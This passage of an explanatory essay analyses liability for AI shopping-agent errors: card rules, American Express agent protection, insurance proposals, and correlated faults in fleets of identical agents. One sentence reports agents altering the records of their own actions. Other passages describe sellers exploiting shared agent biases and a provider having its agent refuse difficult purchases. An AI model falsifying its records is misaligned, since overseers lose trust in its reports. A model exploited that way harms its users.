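| The agent paid again after Leah had told her bank to stop it | Unauthorised, so Leah can claim from the bank | Depends on state law about authority |

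The difference in the middle row comes from a protection that only Regulation Z provides, as NAFCU's *Disputed Territory* (2020) explains.

In practice, the shop may still pay for the agent's error. The Bureau's commentary on Regulation Z allows Leah to dispute the charge without contacting the shop first. Her card issuer can't charge her for the dispute if there was a billing error, and the commentary discourages fees that might deter honest complaints even when there was no error. The issuer may credit her without investigating. If it investigates, it has two complete billing cycles to finish, and it can't take back a credit because of evidence that turns up after that. With only $80 at stake, the issuer has good reason to credit Leah and pass the loss to the shop as a chargeback.

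Mondaq's analysis warns that consumers who dislike what their agents chose have an incentive to describe the problem as a delivery failure. As with Nina's headphones, the shop may not find an $80 dispute worth fighting. Large merchants can use contracts to make the agent's provider cover such losses, but smaller ones are less likely to have the bargaining power.

Another article on Mondaq calls purchases like Leah's "misauthorized". She did delegate a purchase, the agent was genuine, and the shop relied on a valid order. Each party has only part of the evidence. Leah knows what she meant, the provider has the conversation, and the shop has the order. Leah could pursue the provider, though few people would go to court over $80. No US statute settles that dispute, so a court would have to work out what she said and how the agent interpreted it.

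### American Express's protection

In April 2026, American Express promised to cover the errors of registered AI agents, and in October it published Intent Intelligence, a framework for recording what the customer wanted. The Paypers describes how that framework works. With the other services in the company's plan, Leah's purchase would go as follows:

1. The provider registers its agent with American Express.
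2. Leah links her card to the agent.
3. The agent turns her request into a record of instructions and limits, such as the shop and the maximum price. Leah proves her identity and approves the record.
4. The system creates an identifier for the record and a token that encodes its main limits.
5. The agent uses the token to obtain a payment credential, which replaces Leah's card number at checkout. Her approved instructions set the scope of the credential.
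6. American Express can compare the purchase with the instructions when it authorises the payment and again if there is a dispute.

If the agent tried to spend $180, this process could stop the payment. The wrong backpack is harder to catch because it costs $80 and comes from a permitted shop. To catch it, American Express would need to know what was in the cart, and the service for sharing cart details was still in development when the company announced it in April (American Express).

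The provisional terms in American Express' *The next generation of commerce* cover only US cards. If the purchase deviated from the approved instructions, Leah could recover the full $80 and other reasonable charges that the error caused, but she must first try to return the purchase where possible. American Express may refuse a claim if it is fraudulent or if the instruction was subjective or impossible to verify, such as one that used "best" or "really nice".

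None of this was operating for customers in October. The company still says it will offer the protection "in the future" and has not yet published the full terms. It told Digital Commerce 360 that Intent Intelligence had no live integrations, according to ABC Money. American Banker's *Amex tries to 'grease the skids' for agentic commerce* reports thousands of agent payments, but these were made in tests with AI companies.

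Once the protection starts, American Express would bear the loss. Musat (2026) reports that merchants will also be protected from chargebacks when the agent is at fault, and that a payment by a hijacked agent will count as fraud. Asked about the cost, Luke Gebb, the company's head of innovation, said that agents will improve and that confident customers will bring more transactions (Kubinec, 2026, *American Express releases tools to build AI payments*).

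Gebb's answer doesn't explain why providers would improve their agents. The provisional terms don't bill providers for errors. American Express controls registration, though, and could remove an agent that produced too many claims. That would be a severe penalty, but a provider safely below the threshold would lose nothing if its agent made one more mistake.

American Express can also change the terms at any time. If it withdrew the protection, Leah would again depend on returns and Regulation Z, and would need to check her parcels promptly. The agents would be no more careful than before unless their providers had improved them for some other reason.

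### What happens to requests for "the best"

An exclusion for subjective requests gives Leah a reason to be specific. She may get no compensation if she asks for the best backpack for a week in Scotland and dislikes the result, whereas anyone can check whether a purchase matches a request for a 40-litre backpack under $100. Specific requests also help the agent choose correctly, so the exclusion would prevent some mistakes.

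Some services already work this way. Google describes a checkout feature in which the user sets a price for an item and authorises the purchase when the price falls far enough. The agent confirms that the price on the merchant's site matches the authorised amount before it buys.

But providers will also influence the wording. If Leah asks for the best backpack, the agent has to turn her request into a record for her to approve, and she may approve it without reading it closely. A provider might prefer vague instructions because of the money involved. If 1,000 customers each spend $80, to use invented figures, their purchases total $80,000.

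| Instruction the customer approves | Customers unhappy with the backpack | Purchases that break the instruction | Possible claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 40-litre backpack under $100 | 20 | 20 | $1,600 |
| A good backpack under $100 | 60 | 5 | $400 |

The vague instruction leaves three times as many customers unhappy but cuts possible claims by three quarters. If American Express removed agents because of claims over their purchases, a provider could protect its registration by having customers approve vague instructions. American Express would also pay out less, so only customers would have a strong reason to object.

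Even precise instructions leave gaps. Mondaq's analysis of the payment rules describes an agent that books a connecting flight within every limit the user set, but allows only an hour to clear customs and recheck the bags. Comparing the booking with the approved instructions would show no error.

In The Regulatory Review's *Consumer Protection Law Was Not Built for Robot Shoppers*, the law professors Mark Bartholomew and Samuel Becher warn that people who delegate their shopping may lose the habit of comparing products and evaluating them critically. This resembles Klick and Mitchell's cognitive hazard. A rule that rewards precise requests might preserve some of these habits, because Leah has to decide how large a backpack she needs, but she still gets less practice comparing the backpacks on sale.

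### The Agentic Risk Standard

*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposed a way to make the provider share the loss. Its Agentic Risk Standard separates an agent's fee from any money the agent handles for the user. A third party holds the fee in escrow until someone has checked the work. For the money at risk, the user can buy cover from an underwriter, a company that promises to repay a loss in return for a premium.

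Suppose a user wants to exchange $10 for Canadian dollars. He puts the agent's $2 fee in escrow and pays a $0.20 premium. The agent receives the $10 only after its provider deposits $1 as collateral. If the exchange succeeds, the provider receives the fee and gets its collateral back. If the agent loses the $10 and the policy covers the failure, the provider can lose its $1 of collateral, and the underwriter pays the other $9. The provider also loses the $2 fee, so in this example the escrow gives it more reason to be careful than the collateral does.

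If the provider refuses to post collateral, the user can cancel the job or accept the whole risk. The standard doesn't prescribe prices, but the simulation uses two formulas. With M as the money at risk and q as the estimated chance of failure,

collateral = M / (1 + e^(−s(q − m))),

premium = q × (M − collateral) × (1 + λ).

Here m is the chance of failure at which the provider must deposit half of M, s sets how sharply the requirement rises, and λ is the underwriter's margin. For an $80 purchase with m = 0.2, s = 10 and no margin, the formulas give these amounts:

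| Chance of failure | Provider's collateral | User's premium | Collateral the provider expects to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $14.59 | $3.27 | $0.73 |
| 20% | $40.00 | $8.00 | $8.00 |
| 40% | $70.46 | $3.81 | $28.19 |

The riskiest agent's premium is only slightly higher than the safest one's, because its provider bears most of the loss. Leah therefore couldn't rely on the premium to choose a careful agent. But the provider has a clear reason to reduce the agent's failures, provided the underwriter's estimates are good.

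Hua, Peng and colleagues simulated 5,000 jobs with an average failure rate of 15%. When the underwriter knew every agent's true risk and charged no margin, users insured 44.6% of jobs and their losses fell by 61%. When it doubled the premium, they insured 12.6% and their losses fell by 24%.

In the run without a margin, the underwriter ended 1,412 in debt. The paper takes this as evidence that a fair premium isn't enough, but a premium calculated this way should break even on average, so the loss must have been bad luck. An underwriter still needs some margin to survive such losses. Poor information was a larger danger. When the underwriter missed every sign of risk, it charged nothing, users took cover on 82% of jobs, and it lost 67,483.

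The number of failures also fell, by 12% to 23% across the different margins, because providers sometimes refused to post collateral and some users then cancelled. Providers refused more often when the underwriter demanded a lot of collateral. The agents did not become more reliable, since the simulation drew each failure rate at random and never changed it in response to losses. The simulation therefore provides evidence about who pays and which jobs go ahead, but not about whether providers would improve their agents.

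### Verifiable agent insurance

*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, October 2026) proposes that the provider would cover the whole payout. It contrasts this with current practice, in which OpenAI's business terms and Anthropic's commercial terms, both from 2025, limit liability to 12 months of fees, with some exceptions. A user may also need evidence held by the provider.

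Under the proposal, the provider writes a promise as a rule that a computer can check, such as a ban on payments above $100 or to shops outside an approved list. It then deposits money in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that pays out under fixed conditions. As the agent works, software records each action and sends the user a signed fingerprint of the record, so that nobody, including the agent, can alter it later without detection. When the evaluation group METR investigated the July attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, it found agents altering the results of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts it reviewed.

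A user who finds a broken promise files a claim and deposits a bond. The provider then has three days to send the record to an independent verifier. If the record is missing, has changed or contains a violation, the user gets the bond back and a fixed payout. Otherwise, the provider keeps the bond. Running the system costs less than a cent per session on the network the researchers used, so it could be worthwhile for an $80 purchase.

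The researchers tested the rules on recorded runs from three benchmarks.

| Test | Violations found in existing records | Violations found with fuller records |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that trick an agent into harmful actions | 93% | Not tested |
| Customer service for airlines and shops | 18% | 60% |
| Office tasks | 3 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| All tests | 63.6% | 79.8%, with the attack figure unchanged |

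The overall rates look better than they otherwise would because attacks made up 60% of the violations, and existing records were enough to detect nearly all of them. Leah's purchase is more like the customer-service tasks, where an important instruction often appears only in conversation. In those tasks, the fuller records included a tool that let the agent request permission in a form that the rules could check. The reference labels are also imperfect. Three language models voted on them, and the results matched human reviewers' judgments on 51 of 60 sampled runs in the customer-service and office tests.

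False alarms occurred in 6.7% of runs without a violation, or 7.4% with the fuller records. In one false alarm, a user asked the agent to email hotel details to his wife and gave her address in the conversation. The rule flagged the email as a violation because her address wasn't on the approved list.

Both users and providers can abuse the payouts. A user can trick the agent into breaking a promise, which the researchers accept because a reliable agent should resist. A provider can trigger violations in its own sessions and pay the reserve back to itself before customers claim, although this would damage its reputation. Each promise also triggers at most one payout per session, so if the agent breaks the same promise again in that session, the provider pays nothing more.

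### Four possible loss-bearers

| Who bears the loss | Who notices the error | Power over the agent | What tends to spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | The user, if she checks | Can reword requests or leave | Agents whose errors users overlook or can easily reverse |
| Merchant | The merchant sees a return or dispute, but not the instruction | Can block agents or write clearer product pages | Clearer pages, stricter return rules and fewer shops that accept agents |
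| Card issuer | The user reports it, and the issuer compares claims across customers | Can refuse to register an agent | Agents that follow approved instructions, and instructions that are easy to satisfy |
| Provider | The user or a verifier reports it | Can retrain the agent for everyone | Agents that avoid errors users can prove |

A merchant that pays for an agent's mistake usually can't tell it from a customer's change of mind, but the merchant can remove one cause of errors by presenting product information in a standard form. Alenka Grealish, an analyst quoted by American Banker, points out that merchants often don't do this. If the backpack's page had listed its size clearly, the agent might not have misread it.

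The card issuer has better information than any single shop because it can count errors by the same agent at many shops. But the issuer depends on users to report those errors, and Leah may keep an unsuitable backpack rather than arrange a return.

### The case for charging the provider

The main argument for charging the provider is that it can correct the agent for all its users. Having to share scam losses seems to have made British payment firms more careful, and an AI provider has even more direct control over its agent than those firms have over scams. Charging the provider also gives it a reason to fix the agent even if customers who get refunds keep using it.

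The argument against making the provider pay is that it would pay only for errors that somebody notices, reports and proves. Suppose its agents make a million purchases a year and get 2% of them wrong, and each error costs $80. A fix that costs $500,000 would halve the errors.

| Share of errors the provider pays for | Yearly bill without the fix | Saving from the fix |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1,600,000 | $800,000 |
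| 30% | $480,000 | $240,000 |

The 30% figure is based on the assumption that users report half the errors and can prove 60% of those they report. The 60% is the detection rate in the customer-service tests with fuller records. At 30%, the fix isn't worth buying. The provider would save the same $240,000 by halving the share of errors that users can prove, perhaps just by using vaguer instructions or making fewer promises.

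A payout of about $267 for each proven $80 error would restore the full incentive, but users would also profit more from provoking or inventing errors. Fuller records are a better solution because they let users prove a larger share of errors without raising the payout for each one.

A provider can also avoid errors by having its agent refuse difficult purchases, much as some agents in the shielding experiments avoided danger by hardly moving. That might make sense for medicines or plane tickets, but it would make the agent less useful. If the provider paid for every wrong purchase, shops would have less reason to fix confusing product pages, and users would have less reason to explain what they wanted.

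Charging the provider for mistakes should still give it a reason to get sizes, quantities and prices right, as long as someone other than the provider can check the records. It will do little for a request such as "the best backpack", because Leah can't prove that the agent chose badly. For those purchases, the provider's main reason to improve is still the chance that she will switch to another agent.

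## Fleets of identical AI agents updated by one provider

The chance that Leah will switch agents puts less pressure on the provider than one might expect, because her agent is one copy in a fleet and every copy reads a confusing product page in much the same way. Consumer protection developed around human customers and assumes four things about them.

| Assumption | Human customers | Copies of one agent |
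|---|---|---|
| They err in different ways | A confusing page misleads some shoppers | It may mislead nearly every copy that reads it |
| They learn separately | Each person learns from their own losses | A copy learns little that lasts unless it keeps notes or the provider retrains it |
| Nobody can copy them | A careful shopper can't do all her neighbours' shopping | The provider can run a million copies of a careful agent, or of a careless one |
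| Nobody can correct them from outside | A regulator can warn people or charge them | The provider can change every copy in one update |

### A thousand refunds a month

Suppose a million agents each have a 0.1% chance every month of making a $50 error, such as a duplicate payment. Each user would see an error about once in 83 years and lose five cents a month on average. Users learn little from an event that rare, and few would switch agents to save 60 cents a year. Refunding them therefore removes very little useful feedback.

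The provider sees about 1,000 errors a month, which cost $600,000 a year. Protection arguably does less harm to a fleet than to people. Each cardholder had to learn from their own late fees and soon forgot, whereas a provider has to correct the agent only once, and the correction doesn't fade. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) likewise points out that a firm can duplicate an improvement across all its agents.

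This works only if the provider sees the refunds. Suppose a faulty update raises the monthly chance of an error from 0.1% to 0.12%. A provider that hears about every refund counts about 1,200 a month instead of 1,000. The count normally varies by only about 32 either way, so the rise is unmistakable. If shops and card issuers handle the refunds and only 2% of cases reach the provider, it counts 24 instead of 20, a difference that could easily be chance.

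The provider also has to bear some of the losses. A $200,000 fix pays for itself within a year only if the provider bears at least a third of them, through refunds, charges or lost customers.

Finally, the provider has to find the fault. A refund marked "wrong item" could result from a misleading page, a vague request or a bug in the agent, and the provider can tell which only by matching the refund to its record of the order. It can then test a suspected cause by correcting half the fleet. If the 500,000 corrected agents make 400 errors in a month and the rest make 500, the gap is more than three times the usual random variation. The provider is then creating variation among the copies and doing the selecting itself. A trial also limits the damage from a bad update, which could otherwise put a new fault into every copy.

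### When the errors come together

A thousand errors a month make a steady signal only if they happen independently. The expected loss is the same in any case:

1,000,000 × 0.001 × $50 = $50,000 a month.

The standard deviation, which measures how far a month's loss typically strays from that average, is very different. If the errors are independent, it is

$50 × √(1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.999) ≈ $1,580.

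If all the agents fail together or not at all, it is

1,000,000 × $50 × √(0.001 × 0.999) ≈ $1.58 million.

Between these extremes, the fleet might consist of equal groups. In the table, all the agents in a group fail together, but one group's failure has no effect on the others.

| Number of groups | Agents in each | Loss when one group fails | Chance of any loss in a month | Standard deviation |
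|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1 | $50 | Nearly 100% | $1,580 |
| 10,000 | 100 | $5,000 | Nearly 100% | $15,800 |
| 100 | 10,000 | $500,000 | 9.5% | $158,000 |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | $50 million | 0.1% | $1.58 million |

If the copies err independently, a provider that sets aside $55,000 a month can pay the refunds in almost any month. If they all fail together, the provider pays nothing for 83 years on average and then owes $50 million. That bill might bankrupt it and raise the question of a rescue. Past claims give little warning, because an insurer would have an 89% chance of seeing no losses in ten years, even though a fair premium would be $50,000 a month.

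Copies can share a fault without failing at the same moment. Suppose every copy retries a payment whenever a server takes more than a minute to answer, without checking whether the first attempt went through. If different shops' servers are slow on different days, the provider sees a steady trickle of errors and can fix every copy with one correction. But if a large payment company's servers slow down on the busiest shopping day of the year, every copy paying through them may pay twice that afternoon.

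Hadfield and Koh expect AI agents' errors to be more correlated than people's for this reason, and give the 2010 "Flash Crash" as an example. Automated trading probably worsened the crash, which wiped out about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Hadfield and Koh also describe an effect on prices that refunds don't correct. Agents' mistakes about their users' wishes cancel out in a large market if they go in different directions, but if the agents all overvalue the same goods, prices rise for everyone, including people who do their own shopping.

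### One trick for every copy

The main reason to think that protection does more harm in a fleet is that a seller can deliberately exploit a fault that all the agents share. Suppose a shop gets 50,000 visits a year and spends $20,000 on finding a page layout that makes buyers order two items instead of one. Each extra sale earns it $5. If all the visitors are human and the layout fools 2% of them, it brings in $5,000 a year, too little to justify the search. If half the visits come from one fleet and the layout fools every copy, the agents alone bring in $125,000 a year.

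Refunding the users doesn't stop this unless somebody recovers the money from the shop. But the shop needs about eight weeks to earn back its $20,000, so the trick loses money if the provider corrects the agent within a month. Uniform copies are therefore a better target than people but also easier to defend, and which matters more depends on how soon the provider notices.

Even honest sellers can exploit some weaknesses in AI agents. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a project led by Microsoft, simulates a market in which some agents shop for customers and others sell for businesses such as restaurants. The agents search, exchange messages, make offers and pay. Leading models came close to the best possible outcome for customers only when the search was ideal, and they did much worse as the market grew. Every model also strongly favoured the first offer it received,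 which gave fast replies a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality.

A restaurant in such a market gains more from responding faster than from serving better food. Refund rules don't cover the customer's loss, because the restaurant delivers what the agent ordered. The customers and businesses were invented, so the advantage of speed could be smaller in real markets. But every model had the bias, so a customer couldn't have avoided it by switching models.

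Uniformity also weakens market discipline. Copies of one agent, like Père David's deer, offer little variation to select from. Selection acts only when the provider replaces one version with another or when users switch providers. Users who switch must accept the new agent's price, speed and error rate together, and errors that cost 60 cents a year will seldom decide their choice. Ending the refunds would hardly help, because each user would then lose only that 60 cents a year.

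*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) simulated AI agents competing for work on a freelance platform. Unlike a person, an agent could do several jobs at once, and the more jobs each agent could take on, the more of the work went to those with the best reputations. Concentration, measured by the Gini coefficient, was 0.70 when all the jobs needed the same skill and 0.24 when they needed 64 different skills. The coefficient is 0 when everyone gets an equal share and close to 1 when one agent gets nearly everything.

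In a separate test with eight language models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B took the largest market share, 15%, with winning bids that averaged 55% of the client's budget. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best average reputation for quality but came fifth in market share, with 10.9%. Competition between models evidently rewarded low prices as well as good work, though the designers chose how much weight the simulated clients gave to price.

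### Rivals that make the same mistakes

Switching providers helps less if the rival's model has the same faults. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often. Accurate models also made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so a user who switches from one leading agent to another may gain less than expected.

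*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports even stronger agreement. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, worse than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Having several agents vote on an order could therefore add expense without improving reliability.

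Kim and colleagues found a similar problem when one model graded another. The grader overrated models weaker than itself because it accepted wrong answers it would have given too. A provider that uses one of its models to search refund records for faults may therefore miss the faults both models share. All this evidence comes from exam-style questions, where one wrong option may be more tempting than the rest, so models could agree less often when they make ordinary shopping errors.

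### Testing models with Dutch books

Duplicate payments are mostly errors of fact. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) tested whether 15 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, also have inconsistent beliefs that a trader could exploit. They gave each model 60 days of a stock's returns and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall within a given range. Four ranges combine into 14 events, such as "a small rise" or "a small rise or a small fall". They asked each question in a fresh session, where the model couldn't see its other answers, and repeated the test for 100 combinations of stock and date.

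They then played the part of a trader who can bet for or against each event at the model's own odds. The largest profit that the trader can guarantee is

max over b of [min over j of Σ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ)], with Σ|bᵢ| ≤ 1.

pᵢ is the model's probability for event i, and bᵢ is the trader's stake on it, negative for a bet against. Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 otherwise. The trader looks for the bets with the highest worst-case payoff. If no bets have a worst-case payoff above zero, the probabilities are coherent.

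In one example, the model gave a small fall a probability of 0.4000, a small rise 0.3833, and either of the two 0.8167. A trader could buy one contract on the fall and one on the rise, each paying $1, for a total of 78.33 cents, and sell a $1 contract on either happening for 81.67 cents. The payouts cancel, so the trader keeps 3.34 cents, or about 1.1 cents per contract.

The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2% of the total stake for GPT-OSS-120B to 19.9% for Mistral Small 3.2. The models differed much less in accuracy. In further tests on GPT-OSS-120B, irrelevant remarks, such as the user saying they knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of 70%, increased incoherence, in some cases about tenfold. Asking all 14 questions at once removed nearly all of it. Nobody traded on these odds, and the questions covered only stock returns, so the percentages measure inconsistency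 rather than money that users would lose.

Andrews and Sarkar also asked GPT-OSS-120B each question five times, and 95% of the answers were identical in all five sessions. A trader who found a Dutch book against one copy could therefore expect most of it to work against other copies given the same prompt.

Shared context makes models' answers much less exploitable. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked related questions about real future events, such as whether a film would reach a certain score on a review site. When they asked the questions in separate conversations, three models gave exploitable answers in more than half of the cases for almost every rule of probability tested. When they asked them in a single conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in 30 for Gemma 4.

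Users of a fleet talk to it in separate conversations, so the fleet can be incoherent even if each conversation is consistent. Suppose a contract pays $1 if it rains on Saturday, and Leah's agent values it at 55 cents. Her neighbour Omar words the question differently, and his copy of the agent values it at 45 cents. A trader buys the contract from Omar's agent, sells it to Leah's and makes 10 cents whatever the weather. Leah and Omar together lose 10 cents, but one of them wins the bet and the other appears to have been unlucky, so neither sees an error to report. Users can't learn from their losses about an inconsistency that appears only when somebody compares their accounts, and the provider is best placed to do that.

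### Consistent rankings and circular ones

Models do better at ranking options than at assigning probabilities. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had 12 models choose between investments with different returns and risks. When a model preferred A to B and B to C, they checked whether it also preferred A to C. Four models always did, and Claude 4.5 Haiku did so least often, in 85.7% of cases. The money pump in the fruit example would rarely work on these models.

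The scores leave out one weakness, sensitivity to position, because the researchers showed every pair in both orders and then removed the effect of position. When the two investments were identical, nine of the 12 models put, on average, over 95% of the probability on one of the two labels. A shop that controls the order of its list could use this bias to steer an agent between two nearly equal products.

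A shop could also add a decoy. In every model, adding a third investment that was worse than both others changed the odds between those two, although it should not have. For Gemma 4, the average score is equivalent to the odds changing by a factor of about 15. That would turn an even choice into a 94% preference, but it would have little effect where the model already had a strong favourite.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) finds that circular choices can come from a model that switches between several consistent rankings. Suppose a third of a fleet's copies rank apple above pear above quince, a third rank pear above quince above apple, and a third rank quince above apple above pear. Two thirds of the copies then prefer apple to pear, two thirds prefer pear to quince, and two thirds prefer quince to apple. The fleet's majority preferences are circular,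 but a trader can't run a money pump on any single copy, because each copy keeps one ranking. If each copy instead picks one of the three rankings at random for every trade, it accepts all three swaps in a row about 30% of the time.

### Training against a trader

A provider could train its agents to avoid Dutch books before any customer loses money. Andrews and Sarkar suggest that the trader's guaranteed profit could serve as the training signal. Dragonevskiy (2026) tried this in a single-author preprint, *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, on models with 1.5 billion to 7 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones.

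The preprint first explains why ordinary training leaves a model's answers inconsistent. Suppose half the writers in the training data assert a claim and half deny it, and those who assert it wrote 55% of the formal texts and 45% of the casual ones. A model that imitates the texts perfectly will give the claim a probability of 0.55 when the question is formal and 0.45 when it is casual. A trader can then make the same certain profit as with the rain contract. More text doesn't help, because the model already imitates the existing text perfectly. Training has to include a comparison of the model's answers across different wordings.

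Training against a simulated trader cut the trader's profit from inconsistencies between a statement and its negation by a factor of about 100. But half the early runs produced models that gave uninformative answers. For instance, an agent that answers 50% to every yes-or-no question is consistent about negations but useless. Also rewarding well-calibrated probabilities solved this in later runs. The 7-billion-parameter model looked almost perfectly coherent partly because it was nearly certain of most of its answers.

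Such training could replace market losses as a way to make agents consistent. It can penalise contradictions that no trader has found, whereas Loomes and colleagues' auctions left most preference reversals in place. Refunds can't weaken it, because it doesn't depend on customers losing money. It would probably still miss some contradictions, since checking every possible Dutch book becomes impractical as the number of related claims grows. The provider also needs a reason to do it. Andrews and Sarkar found that more coherent models also tended to be more accurate, so providers might improve coherence while pursuing accuracy.

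Training for coherence can't replace losses as a source of care. An agent that is 99% sure a payment failed and 1% sure it went through has perfectly coherent beliefs, and may well pay Alex again. Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, separate coherence from accuracy in a wider range of models. They compare a model's current prediction with the one it expects to hold, on average, after seeing new data. If D is the largest difference between the two in the probability of any event, a trader can extract at most

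D / (1 + D)

of the model's starting wealth for certain, or about 9% when D is 0.1. In their experiments, incoherence often changed which data a model chose to collect, but what those choices cost depended mainly on how accurate its predictions were. A provider could therefore remove every Dutch book it can find while its agents go on making the same $50 error.

### Copies that differ

Agents in use are less alike than the comparison so far assumes, because they have different instructions, memories and tools. Hadfield and Koh note that companies can retrain a provider's base model on their own data. If one passing remark can change a model's forecasts, months of stored conversation should change them more. Leah's copy may have a record that she checks every parcel, while Omar's may have permission to spend $1,000 without asking.

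These differences reduce the risk of a simultaneous failure, but the risk can still be large. If a million agents ran in 100 different set-ups, each of which failed as a unit, the standard deviation would fall from $1.58 million to $158,000, still 100 times as large as with independent errors. Differences in personal instructions may also fail to remove the fault. For example, an agent that buys backpacks and one that books flights can share the habit of retrying payments without checking.

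Variety also makes a fault harder to find. If the error occurs only in agents with a particular shopping tool and a long memory, the provider may see 20 puzzling refunds a month instead of 1,000 similar ones. To trace the fault, it would have to record each agent's set-up along with its refunds, which users may not want.

Memory lets a copy learn separately from the others, somewhat as a person does. An agent that pays twice could write itself a note to check the account before retrying, and the note wouldn't fade. But it can do this only if it finds out about the duplicate payment, and it may never find out if the shop refunds the $50 directly to the user's card.
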